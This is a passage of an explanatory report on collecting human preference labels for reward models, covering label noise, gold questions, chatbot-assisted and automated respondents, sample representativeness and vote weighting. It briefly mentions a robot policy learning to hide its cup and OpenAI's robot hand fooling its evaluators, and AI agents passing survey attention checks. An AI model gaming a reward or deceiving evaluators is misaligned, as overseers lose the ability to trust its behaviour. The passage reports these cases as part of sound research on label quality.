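0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

Each label is then worth (1 − 0.36)², or about 0.41, of an error-free label by the effective sample size formula, so 10,000 labels are worth about 4,100. If the team could find and delete exactly the 2,000 random clicks, the remaining 8,000 labels would be worth 0.64 each, or 5,120 in total, which is about a quarter more than the full set.

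Labellers who always choose the left clip do the same damage as those who click at random, provided that software puts each clip on a random side. They are right half the time, and the reward model can't learn to prefer the left because it isn't given the clips' positions.

But suppose the page always shows the newest policy on the left. If the new policy is no better than the old one, careful labellers split evenly, and the new policy gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the votes. With labels of +1 and −1, that is a bias of 0.2, so these labels are never worth more than 25 unbiased ones, however many we collect. Randomising the sides takes almost no effort and turns this bias into ordinary noise.

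### Screening with gold questions

Teams check labellers by mixing in *gold questions*, which are comparisons with known answers. Zhou made them by pairing an image generated from the prompt with one generated from an unrelated prompt. A robotics team could pair a clip of a robot doing the task with a clip of it doing something else.

With ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight, a random clicker has 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, of which 56 contain at least eight right ones. That gives a 5.5% chance of passing. The same calculation for better workers, and for a longer test, gives:

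| Share of gold questions the worker gets right | Chance of passing, 8 of 10 | Chance of passing, 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random clicking) | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

A ten-question test is enough to remove most random clickers. If they make up 20% of the crowd and everyone else is right 90% of the time, they make up only about 1.4% of those who pass. The flip rate falls from 0.18 to about 0.11, and a label's worth rises from 0.41 to 0.62. The test also rejects 7% of the good workers and costs $2.50 per worker at $0.25 a question. It is much worse at separating good workers from mediocre ones, and doubling its length doesn't help much.

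Workers can also pass the first questions and then stop paying attention, so the questions have to continue. Zhou gave new players mostly gold questions, gave fewer to players who did well, and permanently removed those who did badly. About 6,000 of the more than 16,000 answers were to gold questions, which is a large share to use for checking. The average player got 74% right, but the average label came from a player who got 83% right, because the worst players were removed before they had answered many questions. If the error rates of 26% and 17% are taken as flip rates, a label's worth rises from 0.23 to 0.44. The true flip rates were probably higher, since gold questions are easier than most real comparisons.

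### One careless worker in one environment

Suppose that, with the earlier budget of 200 environments and 100 labels each, one worker labels a whole environment by clicking at random. If the flip rate elsewhere is 0.10, the overall rate rises only to 0.102. A check on the overall average would not detect this, but the environment's 100 labels carry no information. If the worker instead always picks the faster robot, the labels may be worse than having none, because they train the reward model on a consistent but false preference in that environment.

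If five people share the environment and one clicks at random, the environment's flip rate is 0.18 and its labels are still worth about 41 error-free ones. This helps to justify the extra learning time. A few people often do much of the work. Sixteen of Zhou's 188 players gave nearly half the answers, and about 20 people provided most of Bai and colleagues' Mechanical Turk data.

Gold questions also have to cover the different environments, because workers' attention and understanding vary from one to another. Zhou's players struggled with prompts that named obscure celebrities, historical figures or unfamiliar art styles. A worker could likewise answer ten gold questions about kitchens correctly and still not know what good behaviour looks like in a hospital ward.

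With two gold questions per environment, the team would have to write 400. If five workers answer both, the team has ten gold answers for each environment. Two answers are too few to judge one worker there, since a random clicker gets both right a quarter of the time, but the ten together can reveal an environment that confuses most workers. A worker who covers ten environments answers 20 gold questions, which is enough for the longer test in the table.

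### How much random noise training tolerates

Researchers usually study bad labels by adding errors to correct ones. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) altered scripted labels for four simulated robot tasks to imitate human failings. The "Mistake" labeller reversed 10% of its answers. The "Stoc" labeller chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it erred mostly on pairs of clips with similar rewards. Other labellers answered "equal" for such pairs, skipped pairs in which neither clip showed much success, or gave each moment only 90% of the weight of the next, as if they remembered the end of a clip best.

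Two standard algorithms did fairly well whenever the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc labellers. On Quadruped, a hard task with a four-legged robot, the "equal" and skipping labellers were more useful than one that always named the better clip. When two clips are nearly tied, labelling them "equal" may therefore be more useful than naming the better one.

Reward models for text seem much more robust to wrong labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, but they became less confident, with predicted probabilities moving closer to 50%.

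Random flips should have this effect. If people choose answer A 90% of the time and 30% of the labels are then reversed, A wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. A model that learns this rate still picks A, so its accuracy on that pair doesn't change.

The loss is also about as large as the noise would predict. At a flip rate of 0.30, a label is worth 0.16 of a clean one, so the noise is like halving the dataset about 2.6 times. On the dataset where size mattered most, Shen and colleagues found that each doubling added 2.4% to 4.7% to accuracy, so 2.6 halvings should lower it by roughly 6% to 12%. The measured losses there were 6% to 15%. On this rough calculation, large text datasets tolerate noise because they have labels to spare.

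The simulated robots had less margin for label noise because their reward models were small networks that learned from far fewer labels (2,000 in one of the Quadruped experiments). A policy also depends on differences in score, and when flipped labels shrink those differences, the reward model's other errors matter more. The accuracy of a reward model for text is therefore not evidence that a robot policy will work at the same flip rate. Lee and colleagues also note that they didn't test their reward models in new environments, so these results don't show how label noise affects generalisation.

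### Why patterned errors are different

Suppose labellers get 10% of pairs wrong, and these are exactly the pairs in which one gripper blocks the camera's view of its cup. The flip rate is 0.10, the same as for a careful crowd that mislabels a random 10% of pairs.

Random flips would shrink every preference by the same factor, 0.8 here. With the patterned errors, the factor is 1 for nine pairs in ten and −1 for the rest, which involve hidden cups. The reward model learns the reversed preference about hidden cups and can still be 90% accurate overall. Training then steers the policy towards hiding its cup, much as OpenAI's robot hand learned to fool its evaluators. A model's tolerance of random flips is not evidence that it tolerates patterned errors.

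Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They reversed 10% to 40% of scripted labels, either at random or according to a pattern, and trained simulated robots to walk or run. These are the average final scores with 30% of labels wrong:

| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
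|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips that it also scores almost equally | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Patterned errors did more harm than random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but not on Walker. In one extreme case, with 40% of labels wrong, the average score on HalfCheetah was 309 with random errors and 2 when the errors fell on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. Each average covers only five runs, which often differed by 100 points or more, so the small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

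All of these policies used *RIME* (2024), an algorithm that looks for wrong labels and corrects them. It treats labels as suspect if they strongly contradict its reward model's predictions, which works for random flips. An error on a close comparison contradicts the predictions only slightly and is much harder to detect. On HalfCheetah, at least one of three other algorithms did better than *RIME* in 94% of cases, although none of the three had an explicit way of handling bad labels. Cleaning software that passes a test with random flips may therefore not help with a real crowd.

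Some patterns of error do little harm. Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model as the labeller for a task of balancing a pole on a cart. It got 46% of the labels wrong, yet the policy scored −201, compared with −2,237 for the same share of random errors (closer to zero is better). Most of its mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer hardly matters. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, the same model had the same error rate and the policy failed. The error rate alone can therefore overstate or understate the harm, so a team also needs to know which comparisons labellers get wrong.

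Real crowds also show the patterns that were invented for these experiments. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to label each pair of clips of a simulated walker and used the majority answer, which removes nearly all the effect of random clicking. Early in training, policies trained on the crowd's labels did about as well as those trained on scripted labels. After the last round of labels, the crowd-trained policies reached 61% of the score of ordinary reinforcement learning on a standing task, while the script-trained ones reached 96%. The gaps were smaller for walking (80% and 91%) and running (53% and 60%).

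Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. Some of the gap may also come from people wanting something the built-in reward doesn't measure. Either way, inattention can't explain much of it, and better screening wouldn't have closed it.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that crowd workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries they submitted. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about 30%. It roughly halved this share by asking workers not to use language models and by making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste. The answers written with a language model were good but very similar to one another.

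Summarising text is more tempting to hand over than preference labelling, though, because a label takes only one click. In a broader study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) linked the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people to their records on Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no sign of an increase.

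This may be an underestimate, because about three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services and the researchers didn't have those histories. It may also be an overestimate, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

About half of the AI-assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's tool for detecting AI use covers only free text. More than half included attitudes, preferences or other personal judgments. Workers were paid for 99.6% of their assisted submissions, including all 60 where the researchers could confirm that the instructions banned AI and that the study had decided whether to pay.

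At 1% of labels, chatbots are a much smaller problem than the random clicks in the example above. But their mistakes are in the same direction, which creates a shared bias. In the worst case, every label a chatbot supplies is +1 when it would otherwise have been −1. This moves the average by 0.02 if chatbots supply 1% of labels, and by 0.6 if they supply 30%. Workers are probably more likely to use chatbots to compare written replies than clips, since they can paste two replies into a chatbot in seconds.

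Gold questions won't catch these workers, because a chatbot gets most easy questions right. Tracking workers over time is more promising. Twenty-one of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the assisted rate would have been 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend combining evidence about each worker from many studies.

### Fully automated respondents

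AI agents can also complete surveys on their own, so passing an ordinary attention check no longer proves that a labeller is human. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. For *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built a test survey in which even small open models that run on a single computer passed every attention check.

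Researchers dispute how many such agents actually take paid studies. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey is much easier than staying on a platform that tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over time. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of 13 sources of participants, which Prolific also funded. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were poor, like those of older scripted bots, whereas real AI chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the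 result and that outsiders couldn't test its detector.

By contrast, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But people who take surveys at home for money may be more careless than people in a room with a researcher, so some of those who failed could be human.

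The low estimates are more plausible for platforms that check identities, but Mechanical Turk looks risky based on Prolific's own study. Several of the preference experiments described earlier recruited their crowds on Mechanical Turk, mostly before such agents existed, so a team that repeated them now could not count on the same quality.

Video checks may help detect automated labellers for a while. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of agents passed a video attention check. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 online participants solved a check that asks for a number in a video. Such checks fit into a task that already consists of watching clips. They will need regular retesting against new models, and they don't stop a person from passing the check and then handing the rest of the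 task to a model.

### When a filter removes careful people

One way to filter out bad labellers is to remove anyone who often disagrees with the majority. This catches random clickers and needs no gold questions.

In the earlier care home example, 70% of labellers like a fast robot and 30% like a slow one. Suppose half the comparisons depend on speed and the other half on something everyone judges the same way, such as whether the robot drops a plate. A careful labeller who likes slow robots disagrees with the majority on every speed question and agrees on all the others, for an agreement rate of 50%. A random clicker also agrees 50% of the time, so a filter that removes everyone below 60% agreement removes both.

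The filter raises support for speed in the labels from 70% to 100%, and the chance that two labellers agree about speed from 58% to 100%, so the dataset looks cleaner. But if most residents want a slow robot, the filter has removed the only careful labellers who shared their view.

Gold questions avoid this problem as long as they test facts. The labeller who likes slow robots gets all the plate questions right, while the random clicker gets half of them wrong. Zhou therefore excluded matters of taste and scored players only on comparisons with a known answer.

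The team can also repeat questions, showing a pair again later in the session with the sides swapped. Someone with firm but unusual tastes picks the same clip again, a random clicker does so half the time, and someone who always clicks on the left never does. This method needs no known answer, so it works in any environment. It separates careful workers from random clickers less well than gold questions do, because a careful worker with a 10% chance of a slip on each answer repeats a choice only 82% of the time. It also won't detect a chatbot that gives consistent answers.

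Filtering pairs instead of people also has drawbacks. Metcalf and colleagues trained only on pairs with high agreement, and the policy didn't get meaningfully better. The dropped pairs are often close comparisons, which a policy needs once it has learned the basics.

Removing people who disagree is reasonable when disagreement is an error, as it was in Yuan and colleagues' driving task, which had clear rules. If labellers are asked for their own preferences, a team should remove them only for signs that they didn't look, such as failed factual questions, impossible answer times or choices that change when the options swap sides.

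## Labellers who do not represent the people concerned

Labellers who pass every attention check can still have different preferences from the people the robot will serve. Before recruiting labellers, a team therefore has to decide whose judgement the labels should represent.

### Whose judgement the labels stand for

In Coyne's terms, labellers can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or hold authority of their own, and each role calls for a different sample.

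If the labellers' job is to apply the designers' judgement, the team should pick people who can reproduce it, and it does no harm if they resemble the designers. OpenAI chose labellers this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

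Evidence about a fact should come from people who know the answer or are well placed to notice it. For evidence about harm, Coyne considers it more important to include a wide range of people than to include them in the right proportions. For example, a wheelchair user may be the only labeller who notices that a robot has stopped where a wheelchair needs to turn. A handful of wheelchair users may be enough, whatever their share of the population. Evidence about what a community prefers should normally come from a sample with the same make-up as the community, as in an opinion poll.

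Labellers with authority should come from the same kind of sample, and the designers must agree in advance to accept their decisions. Coyne warns that a company could otherwise claim that the public made a choice while keeping control of it.

| Role of the labels | Whom to ask | Is agreement a sign of quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who can reproduce it | Yes, especially agreement with the designers |
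| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Yes, agreement among labellers |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample | No |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | No |

If residents really do disagree about speed, high agreement in the labels may only mean that the team recruited similar people.

The wording of the question should also match the labellers' role. "Which best fits company policy?" asks them to apply the designers' judgement to new cases, while "Would most residents find this too close?" asks them for evidence about a community. If the question is just "Which robot is better?", labellers have to guess their role, and they may not all guess the same one.

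Whether a robot grasped a cup is a fact, so a pensioner in Lagos and a student in Oslo watching the same clip should give the same answer if both can see the gripper. They may well disagree about how close the robot should pass a stranger, which is partly a matter of custom. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that the methods behind preference training came from control problems, where success has a clear meaning, and that applying them to language brought in much vaguer values. A household robot raises both kinds of question. Coyne recommends separating them and collecting labels for each in its own way. This could also save money, since only the question about distance needs a representative sample.

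### Twenty thousand labels from twenty people

People are a sample in the same way as environments are. Some consistently care more about speed than others, so 20,000 labels from 20 people carry the idiosyncrasies of those 20. Let V_person be the variance of people's own true averages, and P the number of people. If everyone gives an equal share of the N labels, the estimate has a variance of

V_person/P + V_label/N

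on top of the error from sampling environments. Suppose V_person is 0.04, so that a typical person sits about 0.2 from the population average, and V_label is 1 as before. With 20 people, the variance is 0.002 + 0.00005 = 0.00205. With 2,000 people and the same 20,000 labels, it is 0.00002 + 0.00005 = 0.00007, about 29 times smaller. The 20 people's labels are worth about as much as 490 labels from 490 different people, and however many more they gave, that figure would never pass 500.

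People probably differ far less on the cup question. If V_person were 0.0004, 20 people would do as well as the 2,000 do in this example.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list the number of people behind three public datasets of judgements about text. One is Bai and colleagues' dataset, another is their own Community Alignment, and the third is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The last column below applies the formula, with the invented V_person of 0.04 and equal contributions from everyone:

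| Dataset | Comparisons | People | Equivalent labels from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 169,352 | 115 | 2,800 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 15,800 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65,000 |

PRISM has less than a sixth as many comparisons as Bai and colleagues' dataset but is worth over five times as much by this measure. The real gap may be larger, because Bai and colleagues' workers contributed very unequally. If 20 of the 115 people produced 80% of the whole dataset, it would be worth fewer than 800 labels. None of this matters much if the labels are about facts, or if the team only wants labellers to apply the team's own judgement to more cases.

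Using more people need not cost much more. In the earlier budget, five people shared each of 200 environments, which makes 1,000 assignments. The team could give 100 people ten environments each or 500 people two each, and the total time spent learning the environments would be the same. The person term adds 0.0004 to the budget's variance of 0.00025 with 100 people, but only 0.00008 with 500, which roughly halves the total. If general training takes 15 minutes at $15 an hour, training the extra 400 people costs $1,500.

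### Correcting a lopsided sample

The formula assumes that the team draws people at random from the population it cares about. Online samples usually overrepresent some groups. A team can partly correct this by *reweighting*, or counting each label more or less heavily so that every group's weight matches its share of the population.

Suppose half the target population belongs to group A and half to group B, but 80% of the sample is from A. A faster robot appeals to 70% of A and 25% of B. The raw share of the sample that prefers it is

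0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 25% = 61%

Each person in A should count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and each person in B 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The reweighted share is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 25% = 47.5%

Weighting the labels turns a clear majority for the faster robot into a narrow majority against it. To train a reward model this way, the team multiplies the penalty for each label by the weight of the person who gave it.

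Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on the few people in B. If w is a person's weight, the effective number of people is

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

If a sample of 1,000 people has 800 from group A and 200 from group B, weighting the two groups equally gives an effective sample size of 1,000²/(800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640, or 64% of the actual number. With only 20 people from B, it would be 78.

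If the sample contains nobody from B, there are no labels to weight up. The population share could be anywhere from 35%, if nobody in B likes the faster robot, to 85%, if everybody does. Collecting more labels from A would not narrow that range.

A team can avoid this by recruiting a larger share of people from small groups than those groups make up in the population. Suppose B is 10% of the target population. A proportional sample of 1,000 has 100 people from B, and its estimate of B's preferences has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A sample with 500 from each group reduces that to about 2 points. After reweighting, this sample has an effective size of 610 people for estimating the overall average, so the team estimates B's preferences more precisely but the overall average less precisely.

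Reweighting assumes that the people from B in the sample resemble the rest of B. Older people who sign up for online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, and the weights would give each of them 2.5 times the influence. Care home residents with dementia are unlikely to sign up. The team may have to visit them, or ask relatives and carers, who would be reporting someone else's preferences.

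### When different people label different environments

It may seem convenient to have one country label all the kitchens and another all the streets. Suppose the labels then show that people prefer the careful robot 70% of the time in kitchens and 50% in streets. This could mean that care matters more in kitchens, or that people in the first country care more about it everywhere:

| Explanation | Country 1, kitchens | Country 2, kitchens | Country 1, streets | Country 2, streets |
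|---|---|---|---|---|
| The settings differ | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| The people differ | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The team has data only for the first and last columns, which are identical in both rows. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to reward less care in streets. If the people differ and the settings don't, that would be a mistake in both countries. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same way would still provide data for only those two columns.

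The remedy is to assign people to environments at random, so that labellers from both countries see both settings. Each person should also label at least two environments, so that the team can check whether someone who prefers the careful robot in a kitchen also prefers it in a street. Letting people choose their own environments would bring the problem back, because city dwellers might pick the streets.

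The same problem arises when people write their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a model that knows little about aliens. If men ask about aliens more often, men will seem to dislike that model, even if women would have disliked the same replies. In PRISM, older people did talk about elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by having at least ten people judge the replies to each of 2,582 shared prompts.

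### How much groups differ in judging text

For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate their replies. The sample included about 300 people each from the UK and the US, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The rankings of the models changed with the sample. One model dropped seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and another rose seven places when only participants in Africa were counted. Some of this is probably chance, since even random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models. Kirk and colleagues also say that the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

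In their most informative experiment, they had a small group choose a model for everybody. They drew between 10 and 100 people, picked the model that this group rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. Groups from one part of the population, such as men, tended to choose models that suited other people less well.

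Average ratings could hide worse results for some groups. In the US sample, 100 white people made slightly better choices for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100 did, but worse choices for people who weren't white. No model suited most people, either. Participants chose the most popular model at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited a much larger sample of 23,404 people in the US and UK. Each person talked to two anonymous models at once and picked the better one. The study covered 28 models and 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each group provided between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and the researchers reweighted the overall results to census figures.

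Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

These shifts may sound larger than they are, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a small change in preferences could move a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the age gap may come from what older people asked about. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to samples like the one they used, but they have released the data for others to check.

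Zhang and colleagues looked for differences in values. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies in their own language. For most prompts, the researchers had written or edited three of the replies to differ along one of two scales, either from traditional to secular values or from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. Most people were near the middle, but every country had many people in each of the four corners formed by the two scales.

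The 21 language models in the study were much more alike. Their replies in English were nearly all secular and self-expressive, a range that covered the positions of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four replies to the same prompt, in 60% to 80% of cases none of them expressed traditional values, or none expressed security. Recruiting representative labellers can't solve this problem, because a religious labeller who has to choose among four secular replies can't show a preference for a religious one.

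Asking the model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Models trained on these more varied replies also learned each set of values much better, although an AI judge, not people, supplied the labels in that experiment. The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, in which 66% of comparisons are in languages other than English. Only 2,215 of its 3,603 labellers belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

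### Asking the public and keeping the final say

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They ranked four replies to each of at least five prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

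The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. The model that applied the document had already learned from human preferences, which may have raised the figure. OpenAI also chose the prompts, about a third of the participants lived in the US, and all participants had to read English.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes the answers suggested, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. On Coyne's account, the participants were a source of evidence, because OpenAI could overrule them. It may have good reasons to do so. OpenAI points out, for example, that someone judging a single reply might not consider the effects of applying the same rule to millions of conversations, such as large-scale political manipulation.

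Some views can also disappear after a team has collected them. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published participants' criteria in a full version and a short one with up to four criteria per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants favoured both including the Islamic context and leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version included neither criterion but kept a request for simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views of the people they surveyed.

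### Volunteers who vote online

Websites where anyone can compare language models collect votes far more cheaply than these surveys. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a visitor writes a prompt, receives replies from two anonymous models and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists strengths of the site, including that voters can't judge a model by its reputation and that many people judge the same models over many months.

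The main criticism is that nobody selects these voters. Petrova and colleagues object that the voters are anonymous volunteers who often judge after very little conversation. Kirk and colleagues describe the site's users as a narrow community that submits many coding and other practical tasks. They used the same method to rank models from the site's votes and from PRISM. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while some open models did better. The different voters may explain this, but the topics may too, since PRISM deliberately asked for conversations about values and controversies.

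Reweighting is difficult on an anonymous site because a team can only weight by what it knows about people, such as the language of their prompts. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, split the site's votes into four groups by language. The votes as a whole favoured a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it served some language groups significantly less well. A mixture of four models gave the worst-served group a better result.

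Companies can make the voters' tastes matter more by competing for their votes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarises findings that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best. The site also showed closed models more often than open ones, which gave the closed models' developers more data on what these voters like. The original paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), also credits the site's operators with substantial efforts to block bots and limit repeat voting. Those measures make votes more likely to come from real people, but they don't change who visits the site.

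The operators of a similar French government site accept the criticism. In *compar:IA* (2026), they say their voters lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that publicity through schools and institutions adds to this skew. They also suspect that visitors write short prompts to test the models, rather than giving them the tasks they would give a chatbot in daily life.

Votes like these are still useful to a team whose future users resemble the volunteers. A company that makes a programming assistant might reasonably prefer them to votes from a census-matched sample, in which most people have never written a program.

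### From text to robots

All of these measurements concern text, which Petrova and colleagues list among the limits of their own study. A team can't infer from a difference in how age groups rank chatbots whether older people want a robot to keep further away. The larger crowd datasets of agents' behaviour can't show this either if they leave out the relevant people. Yuan and colleagues' labellers, for example, were all between 18 and 45, so no reweighting could make their labels represent the residents of a care home.

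A team can measure the difference itself fairly cheaply. Suppose it shows the same 40 pairs of clips, in which robots pass people at various distances, to 100 people under 45 and 100 over 65. With V_person at 0.04, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the team would usually detect a real gap of five points or more. The 8,000 labels would cost $2,000 at $0.25 each. The team should also include some pairs in which one robot plainly drops its cup. If the groups differ on those as well, the likely cause is small video, poor eyesight or confusing instructions, which may also explain the gap on the distance pairs.

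## Combining conflicting labels into one reward model

Three people compare two clips of a robot carrying a cup of tea. Two choose clip A, where the robot moves slowly, and one chooses clip B, where it moves fast. The person who chose B may have hit the wrong key, may have missed that the robot spilled some tea, or may just like fast robots.

When three people label the same comparison and split two to one, how the team should combine their labels depends on why they disagreed. If one person made a slip, the team should use the majority label. If they had different information, it should use the label from whoever saw more, even if the other two disagreed. If the third person simply wants something else, no label is wrong, and the split is information about what people prefer.

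### Counting votes and weighting them

Majority vote treats every disagreement as a mistake. If people are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time with three people and 84% with five.

Majority vote treats all workers as equally reliable. If one worker is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right 87% of the time, so using only the best worker's labels would be more accurate.

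Weighting the votes avoids this. If neither clip is more likely to be the right answer beforehand, a vote from a worker with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the chosen clip by p/(1 − p). A vote from the 90% worker multiplies them by 9, and votes from both 70% workers multiply them by 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44. When the 90% worker picks B and the other two pick A, the odds favour B by 9 to 5.44, which is a 62% chance. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets a weight of

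log(p / (1 − p))

The weight is 2.20 for the worker who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for each of the other two, who together have 1.69. A worker who guesses at random gets a weight of 0. A worker who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so that worker's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Gold questions can supply p. Without them, a team can estimate it from the labels:

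1. Take the majority answer to each comparison as provisionally right.
2. Count how often each worker gave that answer, and use the share as the worker's p.
3. Work out every answer again with the weights above.
4. Estimate each p from the new answers, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

The Dawid-Skene model, a standard version of this idea, infers labellers' error rates by maximum likelihood (*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, 2026).

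This can work because more accurate workers agree with others more often. In the example, the 90% worker agrees with each of the others 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time, while the two 70% workers agree with each other 58% of the time.

The method assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If the two 70% workers both copy the same chatbot, they always agree, so their two votes carry only as much information as one. But they form the majority on every question, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and the best worker's at 66%. Repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates.

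A shared bias has a similar but milder effect. If a gripper is only blocking the camera's view of a cup, but most labellers think it is holding the cup, then the labels of anyone who notices the gripper is empty count for less on every question. Filters that remove people for disagreeing with the majority have the same flaw.

### How much weighting helps

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tested a related method on simulated labellers. The method measures how each pair of labellers' answers vary together and takes the labellers' weights from the main pattern in those measurements (the lead eigenvector of the covariance matrix). This "spectral" weighting needs no known correct answers and no settings to tune.

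Most of the simulated users had error rates between 15% and 40%, roughly what an earlier study had found in people. One hundred random crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 users) judged a simulated walker. Spectral weighting made fewer errors than majority vote about 90% of the time. The gain was usually between 0 and 4 percentage points and was larger in crowds whose members differed more in reliability.

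Chhan and colleagues then trained policies on three simulated control tasks, using labels from two crowds of 15. They picked the first crowd because weighting was about four points more accurate than majority vote there. With that crowd, weighted labels produced better policies than majority vote on all three tasks, and on two of them the policies came close to those trained on true labels. With the second crowd, where the two methods were about equally accurate, the policies differed little.

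The clear gains come from a simulated crowd chosen to show them. The researchers also dropped the best two and worst two of every ten runs. The simulation drew each user's mistakes independently, as the method assumes, so it doesn't show how well weighting works when users share a bias. Every user had to label every pair, so each comparison needed 15 labels.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, used real human labels and didn't need everyone to label the same pairs. They add a reliability β for each worker to the Bradley-Terry formula:

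P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

A reliability β of 1 describes a good worker, 0 a random clicker and −1 someone who reverses the answers. The method learns the scores and the reliabilities together, so it can estimate each worker's reliability from how well their choices fit the scores learned from everyone's labels.

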